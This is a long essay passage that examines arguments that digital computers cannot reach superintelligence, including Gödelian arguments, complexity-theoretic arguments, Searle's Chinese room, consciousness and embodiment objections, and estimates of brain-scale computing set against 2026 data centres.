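Neuromorphic chips imitate the layout of the brain. An ordinary computer keeps its memory apart from its processors and spends much of its time and energy moving data between them. A neuromorphic chip puts small amounts of memory beside many simple artificial neurons, which use little power until a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point system, announced in 2024, has 1.15 billion such neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. This design could suit brain emulation, because moving data also slowed the Fudan simulation. But Intel's neurons are digital circuits, so a laptop could compute anything they can, given enough time and memory. Some other neuromorphic chips use analogue circuits. One is BrainScaleS-2, built at Heidelberg University, whose neurons run about 1,000 times faster than living ones.

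Analogue chips can also run ordinary neural networks, which mainly multiply long lists of numbers and add up the results. If one number is stored as the conductance of a tiny component and another arrives as a voltage, the current through the component is their product. Currents that meet on one wire add up by themselves. A grid of components can therefore do thousands of multiplications in one step, without fetching the stored numbers from memory. In 2023 Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM ran speech recognition on a chip with 35 million of these components. The results are noisy because currents drift and vary slightly, so analogue chips are better suited to running a trained network than to training one.

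In theory, analogue machines could compute more than digital computers. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the 1990s that a neural network with perfectly exact connection strengths could compute functions that no Turing machine can, because one connection strength with infinitely many digits could encode the answers to infinitely many questions. But no physical component is that exact. A current that engineers can measure to one part in a million carries about 20 bits, which a digital computer stores easily.

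A quantum computer works on qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until someone measures them. A classical computer can compute everything a standard quantum computer can, but it may need 2ⁿ numbers to describe *n* qubits. That is about a million billion numbers for 50 qubits, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300. Quantum computers can compute some functions vastly faster, with the largest known gains on special problems such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. A general search through a million possibilities takes about a thousand steps instead of about a million. Nobody has shown that quantum computers would greatly speed up learning or reasoning in general.

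None of this hardware is a plausible route to superintelligence on its own today, because it changes how efficiently a mind might run but does not provide the mind. Its most likely use is to run AI developed on digital computers. An analogue chip that ran a superintelligent network would make premise 2 literally false, but the critic could easily repair the argument by replacing "digital computers" with "machines that compute only what a Turing machine can". The repaired premise would cover emulations and all the hardware in the table except possibly living neurons.

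## Mathematical arguments that digital computers cannot reach superintelligence

Several writers believe someone has proved premise 3, that digital computers cannot reach superintelligence. They rely on theorems about what computers can compute or how long a computation must take.

In the 1930s Turing showed that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which asks for a way to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. People can't solve that problem in general either. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argued in 2016 that no amount of improvement would make such problems solvable. Yampolskiy (2017) replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* that superintelligence doesn't require solving them, because there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

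A proof of premise 3 would therefore have to identify an ability that people have and computers cannot have, and show that lacking it keeps computers from far exceeding people in nearly all domains.

### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

The most famous of these arguments starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A *formal system* is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, with exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved.

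Gödel numbered statements and proofs so that a statement about numbers could also describe the system itself. For any such system S, he could then construct a statement G that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement." If S proved G, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore can't prove G, which is what G asserts, so G is true.

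Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning behind the first theorem can be written as a proof in S, so S can prove that if S is consistent, then G is true. If S could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which the first theorem rules out if S is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, concluded that minds are not machines:

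1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, whose theorems are the statements the machine can produce as true.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel statement that it can't produce as true.
3. A person can see that this statement is true.
4. So no machine can do everything a human mind can.

Lucas argued that adding the missing statement to the machine's axioms creates a different machine, which has its own Gödel statement. A rule for adding Gödel statements endlessly wouldn't help, he said, because the enlarged machine would still follow definite rules. He compared the dispute to a game in which the defender of machines must first name a particular machine, and Lucas then finds something it can't do.

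Turing had already objected that a person who beats one machine in this way has won only a petty triumph, since another machine could give the right answer. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He granted that a machine might do better than a mind "in nearly all respects" and that the question it fails on is rather trivial. Superintelligence means far exceeding the best humans in nearly all domains, so a machine that failed only on its Gödel statement could still be superintelligent. So even if Lucas's argument is sound, it does not establish premise 3.

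### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Most critics think the argument fails at the step where a person is supposed to see that the Gödel statement is true. A person can see only that the statement is true *if the system is consistent*, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent. If the system is supposed to be a complete model of the person's mind, they must know that their own reasoning is consistent.

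According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before the paper appeared. Lucas responded that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could assert that we live on Mars. But a contradiction might go unnoticed if nobody has used it. The logician Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

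Lucas also pointed out that mathematicians can prove a system consistent from outside it, as Gerhard Gentzen did for elementary arithmetic. Such a proof needs further assumptions, which must be consistent in turn, and people can't check all of them from outside their own minds. Lucas finally argued that people may have to assume their own consistency to think at all, but even if they must, that doesn't make the assumption true.

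The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty in 1967. To construct a machine's Gödel statement, a person has to understand the machine's rules in detail, and the rules of a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand that well. People could then be machines without being able to find their own Gödel statement. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help, at least in principle.

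Gödel himself drew a more cautious conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, as the mathematician Roman Kossak explains, he argued that either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind or some mathematical problems are absolutely undecidable. Gödel believed both claims but could not prove either, and Lucas's argument requires the first.

### Penrose's version

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). One version concerns programs that run forever:

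1. Suppose a program A contains every method that mathematicians can use to establish that a computation never stops. A examines a program and its input, and stops only when it has established that this program will run forever on this input.
2. Suppose mathematicians know that A is *sound*, meaning that it never gets this wrong.
3. Number all programs, and let program *k* take any number *n* and apply A to program *n* running on input *n*.
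4. Run program *k* on its own number. If it stopped, A would have established that it never stops, and A would be wrong. So it never stops.
5. Mathematicians now know that this computation never stops, but A can't establish it. So A did not contain all their methods.

Penrose inferred that mathematicians don't rely on any program they could know to be sound. His argument leaves open that they rely on an unsound program, or on a sound one they can't recognise as sound. Penrose found both possibilities implausible for the most careful mathematics, but Putnam and Benacerraf had raised the same possibilities against Lucas.

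Chalmers also rejects these arguments. In a 1995 review of *Shadows of the Mind*, he traced the flaw to the assumption that people know their own reasoning is sound, which leads to a contradiction even without any assumptions about computers. One example is the sentence "I will never firmly believe this sentence." Suppose someone knows that all their firm beliefs are true. If they firmly believed the sentence, it would be false, so they can conclude that they never will. But this proves the sentence true, so they now firmly believe it, which is a contradiction. The same problem arises for any mind that claims to know its own reasoning is sound, whatever it is made of.

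Penrose later proposed that human thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers rejects premise 2 with the general reply that an AI need not be a computer and could use the same processes. That reply does not address premise 3, so anyone who expects superintelligence from digital computers still needs the objections about consistency.

*Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), from Against Professional Philosophy, restates the argument as part of a case against *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), a technical paper, reaches a more limited conclusion. It proves that any procedure an AI uses to check truths will fail to verify some truth. It compares this limit with human ones and adds that AI could still prove things unknown to humanity.

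*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves that an AI that never makes a false claim, and that people trust never to make one, must fail on some problems that a person can solve. But the person's advantage comes from assuming that the system is accurate, much as Lucas assumed that the machine was consistent. The theorem does not apply to an AI that occasionally makes mistakes, as people do.

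### Bringsjord's classes of machines

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) saw no rational or empirical evidence for the singularity, and in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* they compared those who believe in it to people who hold religious beliefs on faith alone. In a reply to Chalmers, the logician and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord tried to show that the argument for an intelligence explosion must contain a mistake.

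Bringsjord's argument relies on classifying machines by what they can compute. A machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory can't check whether the brackets match in an arbitrarily long formula, but a Turing machine can. A hypothetical machine above the Turing level might solve the halting problem, which no Turing machine can solve. Bringsjord argued that a Turing-level machine can never create a machine above that level, so a series of AIs that starts with ordinary computers can never reach superintelligence. He also argued that humans are already above the Turing level, which would mean that such a series can't reach even human-level AI.

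The claim about creation is correct in a narrow sense. If one program writes another, a single Turing machine could run the first and then the second as one long computation. Chalmers gave four reasons why the conclusion doesn't follow.

Intelligence varies enormously within one computational class. If humans are at the Turing level, so are mice, and nothing suggests that Einstein was near the top of that level. The best chess engine plays far better than a beginner's chess program, though both are ordinary programs. Bringsjord's argument works only if superintelligence has to belong to a higher class, and the usual meaning of the word doesn't require that.

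A machine can also use physical processes outside itself. The theorem covers a program that uses only its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. But a program could control laboratory equipment to build a device that exploits an uncomputable process in nature, if one exists. The device's behaviour would depend on that process, even though the program's instructions were all computable.

Chalmers also saw little reason to think that humans exceed the Turing level, since the case Bringsjord made for this in other work relied on Gödelian arguments. If humans do exceed it, he argued, some natural process in the brain must be responsible, and an artificial system could exploit the same process.

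Only two of the replies defend superintelligence on digital computers. The first is that intelligence varies within a class, and the second is that there is little reason to place humans above the Turing level. The other replies argue that superintelligence could be reached on different hardware, so they reject premise 2. The first reply seems decisive against Bringsjord's main argument because it doesn't depend on unknown physics.

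### Whether human-like intelligence is too hard to learn

A task can be possible in principle and still take too long. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*. If a method takes *n*³ steps, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps. If the method takes 2ⁿ steps instead, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second needs about 40,000 years to solve a problem of size 100, and about 42 billion years for size 120.

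The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking may be a form of computation. They argue that creating a human-like mind by machine learning is nevertheless intractable. Their imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, can collect perfect examples of situations and what people do in them, and can use any learning method, present or future. The task is to find a program A, no larger than some limit, that satisfies

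Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of blind guessing. If 4 behaviours out of 1,000 would be human-like, guessing succeeds 0.4 per cent of the time. The program only has to beat guessing by ε(n), which can be small provided it doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

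The proof works by contradiction:

1. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable. The solver receives examples from some source, along with a promise that either a small, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than chance. The solver must say which is true.
2. Suppose Ingenia has a tractable learning method. Run it on these examples several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best.
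3. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, there is none.
4. Ingenia's method would therefore make Perfect-vs-Chance tractable, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

The result depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption that some problems whose answers are easy to check cannot be solved efficiently, even by methods that use randomness. A closely related assumption, P ≠ NP, is also unproved. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported in June that researchers did not yet have a viable approach to settling it.

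In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) identified a more serious weakness in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the examples as samples of human behaviour, but step 2 needs a method that works on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from almost any source. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on those examples. Given the assumption, the proof shows only that no tractable method can learn from every source that a computer can efficiently sample. Computer scientists already knew that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn.

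To show the problem with the proof, Guerzhoy replaced human behaviour with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. The same proof would then show that computers can't learn to label these photographs, although they learned to do so years ago, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Computers succeed at such tasks partly because a learning method can have a helpful *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency towards certain patterns. For instance, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to natural images.

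Supporters might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones that scramble data beyond recognition. Guerzhoy replied that people usually do this with pen and paper, and examples that include the intermediate steps may be much easier to learn from. If the steps are secret, as when someone encrypts a message with a random key, nobody could predict the result, so failing to predict it wouldn't make an AI unintelligent.

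Guerzhoy did not prove that human behaviour is learnable, so whether it is becomes an empirical question. Language models already predict human writing far better than chance, and usually do better with more of the preceding text. Van Rooij and colleagues regard today's systems as "decoys" whose likeness to humans disappears under rigorous testing. They may be right in many cases, but without the theorem their claim is about particular systems and might not hold for better ones.

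In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) added an argument from evolution. If people are physical organisms that arose through a physical process, and if no such process can tractably produce human-level language, then either P = NP or humanity arose by an exponentially unlikely accident. This counts against the broad claim that creating minds is intractable by any means, but it doesn't refute the theorem about learning, because evolution had no examples of human behaviour to learn from.

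Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not rule out every route to superintelligence on digital computers. Ingenia sees only what people do, whereas someone emulating a brain could look at its wiring. Superintelligence also doesn't have to be human-like, just as chess engines play far better than people without playing like them.

### A changing world as a mathematical barrier

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, who published a book on the subject in 2022, make the most recent argument of this kind. Their *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is mathematically impossible because human intelligence and its surroundings are *non-ergodic*. A process is ergodic if its average along one path over a long time equals its average over all possible paths.

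They illustrate the difference with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. If every player starts with $100, the average grows by 5 per cent a round and reaches about $13,150 after 100 rounds. A few very lucky players account for this high average. A player with the typical 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents left, because one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9.

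Landgrebe and Smith then turn to machine learning, whose mathematical guarantees assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. They contend that this is never true of human life, which keeps producing new situations, so good results on past data can't guarantee good results later. They conclude that nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence, and that without a model no computer can reproduce it.

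The conclusion is much stronger than the mathematics supports. A method without a guarantee may still work, and people also have to rely on limited past experience in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith say that brains can respond well to new situations without preparation, an ability they call intelligence. But they are materialists, so they must accept that some physical mechanism provides this ability, and they don't show that a program couldn't work similarly.

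Landgrebe and Smith also consider the objection that a powerful enough computer could simulate the brain's physics. They accept that a system's behaviour may be computable once its equations and starting state are known, but deny that anyone could obtain these for a brain of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. But an emulation may not need that much detail. Shiu's fly model made mostly correct predictions from a wiring map and a single fitted constant, though a human brain would be far harder to model. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation would follow only one path and could not predict an open environment. A living person also follows only one path and can't predict everything, yet is still intelligent.

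### What AI proved in 2026

Landgrebe and Smith predicted in October 2026 that suitable tests would show that machines can't cope with sequences of text absent from their training material. They had reasonable complaints about existing tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming benchmark and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, and some models could reproduce reference solutions they had probably seen in training. Unsolved mathematical problems avoid the risk of memorisation because they have no known solutions.

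In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Early that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory. This conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, quantum computers can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the company's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

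Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, has also certified it. As recently as June, Computational Complexity complained that AI would not produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact in the field.

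These results refute the claim that machines can't find deep new proofs, and they also count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction as worded. The two could answer that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the open-ended situations they had in mind, but that would narrow their prediction.

The results don't refute Lucas or Penrose. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that a certain program, which searches the whole numbers for a counterexample, never stops. Penrose wrote about claims of this kind, but his argument implies only that every sound program misses some true ones, not necessarily this one, and no list of successes can disprove that. Lucas even expected machines to become far better than people at producing many truths of arithmetic.

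Successes by human mathematicians can't show that Lucas is right either. If people can write out a proof in a formal system, a program that lists all the system's proofs in order of length will eventually reach it. Such a program would be far too slow to be useful, so the practical question is how quickly a machine can find worthwhile proofs, and Gödel's theorem sets no limit on that speed.

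## Objections from consciousness, the body, biological complexity and hardware

Some critics use non-mathematical arguments to support premise 3, that digital computers cannot reach superintelligence. They point to something that brains have and computers seem to lack, such as conscious experience or a living body. These critics have to show both that digital computers can't have it and that no system could far exceed people in nearly all domains without it.

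### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and sends back other characters. The rules are so good that the readers think a native speaker wrote his answers. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program.

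The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the reasoning behind the story:

1. A program consists only of formal operations on symbols.
2. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things.
3. Formal operations alone can't produce contents.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

The same program can run on machines made of different materials, so a description of the program leaves out any special powers of brain tissue. Searle thought those powers produce understanding, much as stomach acids and enzymes digest food, which a simulated stomach cannot do.

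Many philosophers reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, and so contain the whole system, without learning Chinese. The dispute continues, but premise 3 doesn't depend on it, because the thought experiment assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker. If the room answered physics questions better than any physicist, people outside could use the answers to build things, whether or not anything in the room understood physics.

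Searle himself drew a much stronger conclusion in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*), and inferred that they could not be a real danger by themselves. That doesn't follow, because a chess engine has no motivation in Searle's sense but still picks the moves that beat its opponent.

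In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine could talk like an intelligent person without thinking. He imagined one that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and looks up its next line. This is a fair objection to defining intelligence by behaviour, but nobody could build such a machine. If each character of English carries about one bit, there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible texts of 1,000 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that does well on unfamiliar problems must work out its answers in some more general way than lookup.

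Chalmers avoided both objections by measuring intelligence through behaviour. He added that systems whose outputs appeared superintelligent would transform the world whether or not they were "truly conscious or intelligent". This seems right, so a critic who relies on Searle has to redefine superintelligence to keep premise 3.

### Consciousness that depends on life or physical structure

Recent critics of machine consciousness mostly distinguish it from intelligence. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defines intelligence by what a system can do and consciousness by whether there is something it is like to be that system. He argues that consciousness depends on being alive. An organism has to keep its temperature, energy and chemistry within narrow limits, and on this view its feelings reflect how well it is doing. Seth thinks conscious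 AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible if engineers make machines more like brains or living things.

Integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argued that simulating a brain would not make a computer conscious, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space around the computer. They suspected that a digital computer would count as many tiny separate systems, because each of its circuits connects directly to only a few others.

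Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs of small systems built from on/off units. One system in each pair was a basic computer that reproduced everything the other did, yet under the theory the two systems had different experiences. The researchers concluded that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in a human brain, without having human experience. So a computer might do everything people do even if this theory, one of the least compatible with conscious computers, is correct.

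Block now defends the "meat hypothesis". Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) explain in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that it distinguishes the role a brain process plays from the mechanism that carries it out. On this view, consciousness might depend on the mechanism as well as the role. Block's evidence includes comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest branch of the animal family tree. At one stage of life their nervous system is almost entirely electrical, whereas the animals most likely to be conscious also use chemical signals between neurons. Evidence from one branch is weak because comb jellies differ from mammals in many other ways.

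Whether any of this bears on premise 3 depends on which version of the biological view is meant. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, distinguish two. In one, machines could process information exactly as brains do but would still lack experience. This version allows machines everything an intelligence explosion requires. Klatzmann and Doerig also argue that nobody could test it. If surgeons replaced part of a patient's brain with an equivalent chip, the patient would go on reporting the same experiences, but under this theory those reports might be false.

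In the other version, biology gives brains an ability to process information that machines can't have. That could support premise 3, but its defenders would have to name the ability and show that intelligence needs it. One candidate is continuous time. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Dean Buonomano argues that digital computers can't support the felt flow of time, because they move in discrete steps and pausing them doesn't affect the result. But if a pause doesn't change the result, the lack of continuous time hasn't made the computer any worse at the task. Replying to Seth in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner says that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

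A stronger objection might be that some kinds of intelligence need consciousness, a possibility that Seth leaves open. Chandaria and colleagues speculate that conscious experience might be what it is like for a system to monitor its own thinking, notice when a situation is unfamiliar and change its strategy. Suppose they are right that general intelligence benefits from such monitoring. A program that can monitor itself will then either do so without needing consciousness or be conscious because monitoring brings experience with it. The objection supports premise 3 only if programs can't monitor themselves well enough, which is a claim about ability that researchers can test.

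Chandaria and colleagues also built a statistical model that combines different theories of consciousness. Using made-up ratings chosen only to show how it works, the model gave a fly a 91 per cent chance of being conscious and a language model about 40 per cent on a generous reading. The fly's higher chance of being conscious does not imply that it is better at mathematics.

### Where consciousness still matters

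Vinge's first route to the singularity was a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. If Searle is right, computers running programs will never be awake, so that route is impossible as Vinge worded it. But a program that isn't awake could still design better hardware, so progress would not have to level off.

Good's intelligence explosion and Chalmers's moderate sense likewise need only machines that design better machines. Von Neumann's and Kurzweil's definitions don't mention consciousness.

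The physicist Robert Logan took the opposite view in an essay whose title calls consciousness "an Essential Condition for the Singularity". The essay appears in *AI and the Singularity*, a collection he edited with Braga (Logan and Braga, 2020). In their editorial, the two argue that human intelligence also includes curiosity, intuition, emotion and humour, and that AI by itself will never entirely replace it. Their example is the discovery of gravitational waves from two merging neutron stars. Automatic software reported a signal at only one detector, because a glitch had made it reject the signal at another. A scientist, Reed Essick, checked the rejected data and found the signal. That is a good reason not to trust the software of the time, but better software could learn to check odd results without having feelings.

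Consciousness matters most to Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with their technology. If the nonbiological part of a merged mind can't have experiences, people might gradually lose consciousness while getting better at everything they do. This would still be a singularity by Kurzweil's definition, because society would change beyond recognition, but it would not be the outcome he hoped for.

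Chalmers thinks such a loss of consciousness is unlikely. He considers a person whose neurons are replaced one at a time with chips that do the same job. If the finished machine has no experience, then the experience either vanished suddenly with a single chip or faded while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Both seem very strange, though he grants that neither is logically impossible.

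### Bodies and values

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that intelligence depends on having a body. AI researchers at the time were trying to write knowledge as facts and rules. Dreyfus pointed out that someone who walks into a kitchen notices the kettle and ignores the number of floor tiles because of their needs, habits and physical skills, without consulting a list of facts to decide what matters. A program would need rules to tell it which facts are relevant, then more rules to tell it when those rules apply, and so on without end.

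This was a perceptive criticism of the AI of its day. But Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanism that works below the level of symbols and explicit rules. Artificial neural networks, which learn from examples, are mechanisms of roughly that kind, and they run on digital computers. His argument therefore counts against one way of programming digital computers, not against using them at all.

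Heylighen, who proposed the Global Brain, also argued that an intelligent system needs values to decide which problems are worth solving, and that it can get them only from a rich environment. A program shut off from the world would lack these values, so its self-improvement would slow down and level off. Chalmers replied that engineers can build in whatever a body and a culture contribute. They could put an AI in a robot surrounded by other intelligent systems, or simulate its surroundings as well as its brain, though simulating both would take more computing power. If Chalmers is right, Heylighen's objection applies only to an AI that its makers keep isolated.

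Engineers have started work on the robots. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google connected a general-purpose language model to a wheeled robot with one arm. Given a request such as cleaning up a spilled drink, the model rated how useful each of the robot's skills would be as the next step. A second program rated how likely the robot was to succeed at each skill, and the robot used the skill with the best combined rating. Of 101 requests in a mock kitchen, the system planned suitable steps for 84 per cent and completed 74 per cent.

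A person would have done much better, but the language model had learned from text rather than through a body and could still apply some of that learning to physical tasks. Defenders of embodiment can fairly answer that a robot with nothing at stake, which doesn't have to find food or avoid injury, still lacks what makes a body important. They would then have to say which tasks it will fail at for that reason. Mathematics is apparently not among them, since the system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had no body.

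An AI that remained physically clumsy might not count as superintelligent, because the definition of superintelligence covers nearly all domains. But it could still do research, and explosive growth in economic models requires machines that contribute to research, not machines that can do everything.

### Whether a machine must model the mind it matches

Landgrebe and Smith's argument about a changing world is part of a broader argument about complexity in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The brain and nervous system form a complex system. Its parts keep changing how they affect one another, and it constantly exchanges energy and signals with its surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no mathematical model of such a system can be accurate enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that computers can only run mathematical models.

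Their conclusion that no computer can match human intelligence depends on the further premise that a machine must model the human mind to match it. Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher who replied to Chalmers, relied on a similar premise when he said that designing a greater-than-human system would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology.

Evolution produced human intelligence by keeping variations that worked, which shows that intelligence can arise without anyone modelling it first. Machine learning also keeps changes that improve performance, and the engineers who train a network often can't explain how the result works. Chalmers likewise replied to Aleksander that learning and artificial evolution can reach intelligence by a route quite different from the human one.

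Shulman and Bostrom raised a serious objection to the example of evolution, which is that intelligence might need so much luck that it evolves on very few planets. Anyone who wonders how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, so we can infer little about the difficulty from its evolution on Earth. Chalmers accepted that this weakens his evolutionary argument, and ranked that argument below the one from brain emulation. Octopuses are some evidence against the need for extreme luck, because they evolved considerable intelligence separately from mammals. A need for luck would make a blind search take longer, but it wouldn't restore the premise that success requires a model.

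Protein folding is a smaller example of the same point. A protein is a chain that folds into a shape through the interactions of thousands of atoms. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which had learned from known structures, predicted many of these shapes about as accurately as laboratory experiments, without simulating how the chain folds. Proteins are far more regular than minds, as Landgrebe and Smith could answer. But language is closer to their subject, and language models learn to write it without a model of the brains that produced their training text.

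The premise does hold for brain emulation, which aims to copy a mind, but even there Landgrebe and Smith ask for too much accuracy. Complex systems are often *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences grow until two nearly identical systems behave quite differently. One example is the repeated application of a rule that turns a number x into 4x(1 − x). If one sequence starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000001, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step, and after about 25 steps the two sequences are unrelated. But both spend about a third of their time below 0.25, as does a sequence from almost any other starting point. A computer that rounds its numbers still reproduces this overall pattern, even though it gets the individual values wrong.

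Klatzmann and Doerig point out that weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks, but computer models still reproduce how hurricanes form, how big they grow and how fast they move. An emulated brain would likewise drift from the original and think different thoughts. So would a perfect biological copy, since real synapses often fail at random to pass on a signal. A person is no less intelligent for having different thoughts because a few synapses failed. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that intelligence depends on the exact path of brain activity rather than its general pattern.

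### How much computing a brain does

In his 1993 essay, Vinge described a more practical doubt. At a supercomputer company's August 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain. Most agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. But a few suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, Vinge wrote, the computers of the time might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and the singularity might never come.

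The largest computers of the early 1990s did at most about 10¹¹ operations a second, so the pessimists' estimate for the brain comes to about 10²¹. Later estimates vary mostly because they measure different things. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith asked what a computer would need to perform the brain's tasks. He thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Copying the brain's mechanisms takes much more. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) estimated that an emulation tracking the electrical activity within each neuron would need about 10²² operations a second.

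For scale, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 was Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, according to the research group Epoch AI. If each H100-class chip and its share of the other equipment use 1.5 kilowatts, the data centre could power about 630,000 such chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would do roughly 6 × 10²⁰ operations a second in total.

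| Estimate for one human brain | Operations a second | Brains the data centre could match |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, performing the brain's tasks | 10¹⁵ | 600,000 |
| Takahashi, the brain's own calculations | 10¹⁶ | 60,000 |
| Emulation on 20,000 H100-class chips | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 30 |
| The pessimists of 1992 | 10²¹ | 0.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed emulation | 10²² | 0.06 |

The comparison is rough, partly because AI chips use less precise numbers than the supercomputers of the 1990s did. Still, a single site now comes close to the computing power that the pessimists attributed to the brain. Hardware would remain a serious obstacle only if the estimate in the bottom row is right and a machine has to copy the brain in that much detail to match it.

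The brain's great advantage is energy efficiency. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or 10¹⁵ per joule. The data centre performs about 7 × 10¹¹ per joule, so the brain is about 1,500 times as efficient. The data centre would need about 15 kilowatts to match the brain's estimated speed.

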